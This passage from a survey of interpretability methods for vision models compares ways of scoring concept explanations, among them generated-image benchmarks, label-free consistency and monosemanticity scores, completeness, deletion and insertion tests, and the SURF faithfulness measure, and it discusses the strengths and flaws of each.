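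Across all types and sizes, SAEs that matched the labels better also tended to respond better to edits on synCUB. On synCOCO, the two measures were almost unrelated for groups of latents and negatively related for single latents.

### How closely generated images resemble photographs

A unit may respond differently to a generated picture than to a photograph of the same thing. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested this for 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects. They used three image generators to produce 200 pictures of each concept and collected 50 to 120 photographs of it. They computed a concept activation vector from each set, using four networks.

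The average cosine similarity between the vectors from generated images and those from photographs was 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator. This is hard to interpret without a baseline. Both vectors point away from the same set of unrelated images, so even vectors for two different concepts would probably be somewhat similar.

The differences between concepts are easier to interpret. The supplement to *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* gives similarities of 0.71 to 0.87 for "honeycombed" but only 0.15 to 0.32 for "fin". The fin photographs were meant to help explain how networks recognise a tench, a freshwater fish, but the prompt didn't mention fish, so the generators may have drawn other kinds of fin. Similarity also varied between generators. For "cloister", it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.39 with GPT-Image-1.

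Astolfi and colleagues also compared the images using CLIP's vectors. The average similarity was 0.74 among photographs of the same concept and 0.67 to 0.71 between photographs and generated pictures, so by this measure the generated pictures are almost as similar to the photographs as the photographs are to one another. But the generated pictures are much more similar to one another, at 0.86 to 0.91. If a generator draws every apple large and in full view, a unit that misses small or partly hidden apples will appear to detect apples perfectly.

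Replacing photographs with generated pictures also changed how important the concepts seemed. Importance scores differed by about 0.04 on average, which is large relative to the average score of 0.07 with photographs. For stripes on a zebra, the score was 0.195 with photographs and 0.111, 0.089 or 0.033 with generated pictures.

Kopf and colleagues found similar activations for generated and real images, which seems to conflict with these results, but they tested neurons for whole classes, such as "coffee mug", which generators can draw well. Their result is good evidence that tests like CoSy work for common objects. For parts, materials and ambiguous words, it is safer to compare some generated pictures with photographs first.

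### What people still have to check

Generating images is cheap. Astolfi and colleagues paid about \$150 for roughly 10,000 images from GPT-Image-1, or 1.5 cents each. At that price, the 50 images CoSy needs for an explanation would cost \$0.75, about as much as the \$0.72 sample of human ratings, and researchers can reuse them for any unit with the same explanation. The other two generators ran on an ordinary graphics card and took 5 to 10 minutes per concept.

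Most of the work is finding the pictures that came out wrong. For SUB, Bader and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of 1,485 combinations and kept about 5% of them. A vision-language model did most of the filtering, and people checked 40 pictures per attribute.

Klotz and colleagues used a classifier to flag doubtful edits, but it missed many of them. When people checked 2,504 synCOCO pairs that the classifier had passed, they rejected 36%, mostly because part of the object was still there. For synCUB, people reviewed only the flagged pairs and removed 130, or about 8% of them. In a later check, reviewers who didn't know which pairs had been flagged rejected 21% of the flagged pairs and 11% of the others. Around a tenth of the pairs that nobody reviewed are therefore probably faulty. Klotz and colleagues' description also suggests that synCUB keeps some pairs in which other attributes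 changed.

Filtering also affects which concepts a benchmark can test. Bader and colleagues kept only attributes that their vision-language model recognised at least 90% of the time in real photographs, so SUB leaves out the ones that are hard to see. SUB takes all its attributes from CUB's list, and synCOCO uses COCO's 80 categories, so neither can show that a unit responds to a concept outside those lists, such as ship masts.

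The editing method behind synCUB could help with patterns that have no name, because the editor can copy an attribute from a second photograph. A researcher could take an image that strongly activates a unit, have the editor transfer the suspected pattern to other images, and check whether the unit activates on them too. The prompt would still have to specify which part of the photograph to copy.

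## Scoring explanations without concept labels

Scoring methods that use raters, labelling models or image generators all depend on having a word for the concept. If nobody thinks of "mast", these methods can't fairly score a unit that responds to ship masts. Label-free scores avoid this problem. Some measure whether the images that activate a unit share a visible pattern, and others measure how much the model's output depends on the unit.

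### Comparing the regions that activate a unit

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found their mast unit while comparing FaCT's concepts with PartImageNet's part labels. PartImageNet labels only the body and sail of a boat. The closest label for a white blaze on a dog's face is "quadruped head". If the blaze covers a tenth of the head, a unit that responds to exactly the blaze has an IoU of 0.1 with that label and looks like a poor head detector. Other units responded consistently to grass, helmets, a floral dress and the windows of a minivan, which the labels also left out.

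Their alternative, the C² score, uses DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels. It works like this:

1. For each image $I$ that activates the unit, compute how much each pixel contributes to the activation.
2. Run DINOv2 on the image, enlarge its grid of feature vectors to one vector per pixel, and subtract the average vector of the whole dataset.
3. Average the pixel vectors, giving more weight to pixels that contribute more. The result, $e_I$, describes the region that activates the unit.
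4. Compare the regions from every pair of images by cosine similarity, giving more weight to images that activate the unit more strongly.
5. Average over all $K$ units, and subtract the result for randomly chosen regions.

If $s_I$ is the image's share of the unit's total activation, the formulas are

$$\text{consistency}_k = \sum_{I \neq J} s_I\, s_J \cos(e_I, e_J)$$

$$C^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{consistency}_k - \text{consistency}_{\text{random}}$$

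Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to the wheels of a bus, a car and a bicycle, and the pairwise similarities between these regions are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each $s_I$ is 1/3 and each pair counts twice, so the consistency is 2/9 × 2.1, or 0.47. If the third image shows a dog instead of a bicycle and the similarities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the consistency falls to 0.20. Three identical regions would score only 0.67, because the formula leaves out comparisons of an image with itself. This omission matters less with more images, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use at least ten for most units.

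The score needs a random baseline because some methods find separate concepts for each class. Such a concept is scored only on images of one class, such as school buses, which resemble one another regardless of what the concept responds to. Random regions had a consistency of 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 on average within a single class. Subtracting 0.40 removes this advantage, but it also limits class-specific concepts to a score of about 0.60, even when their regions are identical. FaCT's concepts are shared across classes, so they can score almost 1.

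The fairest comparison for FaCT's concepts is with the ordinary channels of the same kind of network, because both are shared across classes. In the last block of a ResNet-50, the concepts scored 0.37 and the channels 0.09.

To compare the score with human judgement, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked 38 volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how interpretable units were, based on the ten images that activated each one most. For units in late layers, every volunteer's ratings correlated positively with the units' consistency. The correlation was above 0.4 for 33 volunteers and above 0.7 for 20. This is encouraging, but the study was designed to compare FaCT with ordinary channels, and part of the correlation may reflect the difference between those two groups.

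The same study supports comparing regions instead of whole images. Highlighting the pixels that activated a unit made some early-layer units much easier to interpret. The average rating for a unit that responds to upward-facing curves rose by 2.5 points.

### Monosemanticity scores

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score (MS), which compares whole images. They rescale a latent's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. With $a_n$ for the rescaled activation on image $n$ and $u_n$ for the image's DINOv2 vector, the score is

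$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m \cos(u_n, u_m)}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

(The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. A latent that is zero on most images would then always score close to 0, which doesn't fit the reported scores of 0.9 and above.)

Suppose two parrots activate a latent at 1 and 0.8 and a ruler activates it at 0.1. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 and the ruler has a similarity of 0.05 to each of them, the MS is 0.74. If the ruler's activation rises to 0.9, the MS falls to 0.33.

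To check the score against people's judgement, Pach and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers two grids of 16 images, each containing the images that most strongly activate one neuron, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 questions with three answers each, the majority chose the neuron with the higher MS 79% of the time. The figure was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8. This is good evidence that DINOv2's similarities match people's, but we can't infer much from it about the images that activate a neuron more weakly, because the workers never saw them.

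In every layer that Pach and colleagues tested, CLIP's best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The 1.00s come mostly from very wide SAEs, where a latent may be active on only a few nearly identical photographs, so looking at all latents is more informative. In an SAE with as many latents as the layer has neurons, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the original neurons. Scores rose overall until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer and then fell. But Klotz and colleagues found that the average MS barely distinguishes trained SAEs from untrained ones.

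Comparing whole images also puts some good concepts at a disadvantage. A latent that detects wheels perfectly is active on images of buses, bicycles and aeroplanes, which look quite different overall. A latent for hockey games scores higher because whole photographs of hockey games look alike.

Scores also depend on the feature model used to compare images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. With CLIP, a latent that is active on random images therefore gets an MS of about 0.52. The same SAEs scored highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. C² largely avoids this problem by subtracting the average vector and the random baseline.

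Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside model. For two images that activate a latent, let $B_n$ and $B_m$ be the sets of all latents that are active on each. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) is the average, over such pairs, of

$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

This is the IoU of the two sets. The idea is that a latent for bird wings is usually active together with latents for beaks and feathers, while a latent with several unrelated meanings is not consistently active with the same other latents. TMS agreed well with MS with DINOv3 features, where correlations were above 0.75 for 16 of 18 SAEs. With CLIP features, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

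In one case, TMS also ranked two latents more sensibly than MS did. TMS scored a latent that responds to islands and musical instruments at 0.12 and one that responds to animals, textures, boats and food at 0.05, while MS ranked the second latent higher.

But TMS gives higher scores to latents that appear in consistent settings. A wheel latent may score low even if it detects wheels perfectly, because the other latents active with it differ between buses, bicycles and aeroplanes. TMS also uses the SAE to evaluate the SAE's own latents. Filus and Pokuciński suggest also checking how much the images' feature vectors vary, in case latents are active together for no good reason.

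### Two scores for mixed meanings

An average similarity can't distinguish a loose concept from two unrelated ones. Suppose five patches of wheels and five of manhole covers activate a unit, with similarities of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between groups. The average over all pairs is 0.46. Ten patches of fur from different animals could have the same average without falling into groups.

In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues compare two scores that look for separate meanings. Both start with the 15 images that activate a concept most strongly, and both use the regions responsible:

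- **Concept Polysemantic Entropy (CPE)**, from an earlier study, has a vision-language model describe each region in a short phrase and merges phrases with similar meanings. The score is the entropy of the resulting list, scaled to between 0 and 1.
- **The Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS)**, their own proposal, sorts the regions' DINOv2 vectors into two to six clusters and measures how clearly the clusters separate. A concept counts as mixed if the separation exceeds a threshold, and a model's VPS is the share of its concepts that are mixed.

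VPS measures separation with the silhouette. If $a$ is a region's average distance to the other regions in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the concept's silhouette is the average over its regions. In the example above, with 1 minus the similarity as the distance, $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.9, so the silhouette is 0.89. For the fur patches, it would be close to 0.

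CPE depends heavily on wording. If the vision-language model describes 15 wheels as "wheel", "tyre", "rim", "hubcap" and "spokes", three times each, and the phrases aren't merged, the entropy is 1, the highest possible value and the same score that five unrelated objects would get. A mixture can also go undetected if the model uses one phrase for things that look different.

In related work on language models, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores for concept-based explanations give similar results when repeated (*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*). They rejected four scores for low reliability, including one in which a language model describes a unit and then guesses its activations from the description.

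Alshami and colleagues applied CPE and VPS to five CBMs that learn without concept labels. Nearly all of the models scored as highly mixed on CPE. CFM and MSAE were among the worst on CPE but were the top two on VPS. Both use Matryoshka SAEs, which train small subsets of their latents to reconstruct the activations without the others. The VPS result agrees with earlier user studies, which found the models' concepts mostly unmixed.

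This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Alshami and colleagues introduced VPS in the same paper where they report that CPE contradicts the user studies, and those studies came from the models' developers. Jonas Fischer and Bernt Schiele, who co-authored the benchmark, also helped develop CFM.

A new study with 45 participants and 60 concepts is more independent of the earlier studies. Participants' judgements of how mixed each concept was correlated at 0.51 with VPS and 0.18 with CPE. Alshami and colleagues report both as significant, with $p$ = 0.023 for VPS and 0.002 for CPE. If both correlations cover the same 60 concepts, these values can't be right, because the stronger correlation should have the smaller $p$. A correlation of 0.18 across 60 concepts would normally give a $p$ of about 0.18. VPS had the stronger correlation, but Alshami and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't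 shown that the difference is significant.

They repeated the test on COCO with a threshold of 0.10. Coherence in the table is the average similarity between the regions that activate a concept, much like C² without the random baseline.

| Model | Mixed concepts (VPS) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33% | 0.27 |
| D-CBM | 38% | 0.19 |
| MSAE | 39% | 0.35 |
| DN-CBM | 62% | 0.19 |
| SALF-CBM | 65% | 0.16 |

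These percentages depend on the threshold. A silhouette of 0.10 means the clusters are barely separated, and a clustering algorithm will divide even a single loose group. At strict thresholds, all five models look mostly unmixed.

The ranking is more stable than the percentages. When Alshami and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with either of two other feature models, CFM and MSAE had the lowest VPS on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10. Some rankings changed at higher thresholds.

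VPS also misses any second meaning that doesn't appear among the top 15 images, such as the invertebrates that activate the train neuron in ResNet-50.

### How much of the output the concepts explain

Completeness scores measure whether a set of concepts contains enough information to recover the model's answers. In the version that Yeh and colleagues describe, a small network learns to turn the concept scores back into the model's activations, and the rest of the model then classifies the images. If $A_c$ is the accuracy from concept scores alone, $A_m$ the accuracy of the original model and $A_r$ the accuracy of guessing, then

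$$\text{completeness} = \frac{A_c - A_r}{A_m - A_r}$$

If a ten-class model is right 90% of the time, concepts that allow 70% accuracy have a completeness of 0.75. Yeh and colleagues suggest that users try labelling more concepts if they get a low score.

In the odd-or-even example, the full set of inputs has a completeness of 1, and leaving out any single input reduces it to 0, so a set of concepts can score low even when only one is missing. A high score doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, since CBMs can classify images even with random words as concepts.

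Deletion and insertion scores measure how a model's predictions change as concepts are removed or restored, which requires class labels but no concept labels. Alshami and colleagues first set each concept to zero on its own and measure how much the score for the correct class changes. For deletion, they then remove the concepts one by one, from most to least important, and plot the accuracy. For insertion, they start with every concept at zero and restore them in the same order. They summarise each curve by the area under it. A small deletion area and a large insertion area suggest that a few concepts account for most of the prediction.

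The results are easy to misread, as the supervised CBMs on PartImageNet show:

| Model | Accuracy with all concepts | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 71% | 0.062 | 0.652 |
| MCBM | 72% | 0.089 | 0.501 |
| CEM | 75% | 0.502 | 0.668 |
| three hard CBMs | 9–10% | 0.008–0.010 | 0.095–0.108 |

The hard CBMs have by far the smallest deletion areas because their accuracy starts very low. Their areas divided by starting accuracy are about 0.08 to 0.11, similar to the ordinary CBM's 0.09. CEM's large area reflects a real difference in the model, which seems to spread its evidence across many concepts.

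A steep drop in accuracy can also come from removing something every prediction needs. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from an early layer of FaCT, it collapsed after only a few deletions. They traced this to a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. They then repeated the test without deleting those concepts, and FaCT's own contribution values still identified important concepts better than the other methods did.

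### An attempt to measure unfaithfulness

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues that deletion and completeness, as researchers have used them, do not measure whether an explanation reflects the model's computation.

Scoring explanations by deleting concepts is open to two objections. First, it isn't clear how to remove a concept. Researchers have painted pixels grey, filled them in with an image generator, and set weights or concept scores to zero, but none of these methods is guaranteed to remove one concept completely and leave the others intact. Second, the altered input may be unlike anything the model has seen, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model handles ordinary images. In earlier work on a different kind of explanation, researchers exploited this by changing a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs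 to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature.

These objections apply less strongly to SAE latents. Most latents are zero on any given image, so setting one to zero is a fairly ordinary change, although setting the fifty most important ones to zero at once is not.

Kumar and Ahuja object that completeness scores can depend too much on the network that converts concepts back into activations, which a person reading the explanation doesn't have. The scores also leave out the importance values that are part of many explanations, and they cover only one class per image.

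Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), adds up the concepts as a reader might. If $c_{ik}$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $i$ and $\alpha_{ik}$ its stated importance, the explanation predicts the class score

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, c_{ik}$$

They convert these scores into class probabilities $\hat{p}_i$ and compare them with the model's probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

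If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2, although both give the first class the highest probability. A second version of the measure compares the class scores directly.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation consists of the weights of the model's own last layer. They randomised the importance values, then the concepts as well. The table gives the error in the probabilities under each measure.

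| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| completeness, with a learned network | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| reconstruction without a learned network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| SURF | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The completeness measure scores random concepts far above perfect ones. The second measure detects random concepts but not random importance values. Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly. However, Kumar and Ahuja designed both SURF and the test, and the test rewards the properties they had chosen for SURF.

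They then tested seven methods that discover concepts without labels, on a ResNet-50 that recognises about 100 kinds of object. Here are four of them:

| Method | Images where explanation and model choose the same class | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.63 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. For CRAFT and ICE, this is partly because they were designed for a different purpose. They find concepts for each class using only that class's images, so their bus concepts may explain "bus" well and still give a meaningless score to a photograph of a dog. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know why the model chose "bus", but explaining why it chose "bus" over "truck" requires accurate scores for both classes.

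SURF works only for the last layer, where class scores are weighted sums. It also doesn't measure whether people can understand the concepts, so the model's own weights would count as a perfect explanation, even though they are what needs explaining.

### Which question each score answers

The opening section distinguished whether a unit tracks a concept, whether the model uses the unit, and whether people understand the explanation.

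| Score | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| C², MS, TMS, VPS | tracking, but only whether the unit responds to one pattern, not which one |
| completeness, SURF | use, indirectly: whether the concepts can reproduce the output |
| deletion, insertion | use, by changing the concepts |
| people's predictions of activations | understanding |

Like recall, the scores in the first row use only images that activate the unit. The flying-bird unit can get an excellent C² score, and the score is the same whether the unit is named "flying bird", "bird" or "sky", because the calculation doesn't use the name.

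Their correlations with human ratings give some indirect evidence about understanding. Li and colleagues use coherence as a stand-in for how readable a concept is, but acknowledge that it may not capture everything readers need.

A more direct test of understanding, which also needs no concept labels, is whether people can predict which images activate a unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) ran this test on 84 units in each of nine models, with at least 63 participants per model, and used the share of correct answers as the score. The test needs new participants for every model, whereas VPS took less than an hour per model to process PartImageNet's 2,405 test images on one graphics processor.

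Some label-free scores answer none of the three questions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trains each SAE three times from different random starting points and measures how closely the learned directions match. A concept that appears in only one run may be an accident of training, but a direction can also reappear in every run without meaning anything to people. The study also counts unused and duplicate directions to check whether the consistency comes from learning fewer distinct concepts.

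### Does the judge need human categories?

The case for label-free scoring is that a model need not divide images the way annotators do. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues point out that scoring units against part labels assumes every concept should match a labelled part. FaCT's concepts include fur, shorelines and patches of bright yellow, which do not belong to any single object. Whether such patterns need names is disputed, but a consistency score can be useful either way.

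Critics can reply that most users will eventually want a name for each unit, and that even a consistent unit can be given the wrong one. In FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball photograph that the model had misclassified as volleyball, and described two of the concepts involved as limbs and a person with a shirt. When they named the units automatically with CLIP-Dissect and chose the best of three suggestions for each, they got "flexible" and "rugby". Nobody could have detected either error from a high C² score.

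A consistent pattern can also be in the wrong place. In CBM-Bench, the supervised CBMs had an average coherence of 46% to 52% on CUB. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the heat maps may consistently cover the whole object instead of the part. If the map for "grey leg" always covers the entire bird, the highlighted regions will look similar because birds look similar.

The other criticism is that the score depends on how DINOv2 represents similarity. If DINOv2 gave wheels and manhole covers nearly the same vector, a unit that responds to both would appear consistent. The problem is greater when the model being evaluated is related to DINOv2. CFM, for example, builds on features that Alshami and colleagues call DINO-CLIP, so it may represent similarity in much the same way. Their tests with two other feature models reduce this concern, but those models were an earlier DINO and a version of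 CLIP.

Human categories may also matter more than the defenders allow. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that people understood a model's features better when the model grouped images into the same broad categories people use. Agreement on fine visual detail didn't have this effect. A unit that follows different categories could therefore score well on C² and on deletion even if people can't predict what it will respond to.
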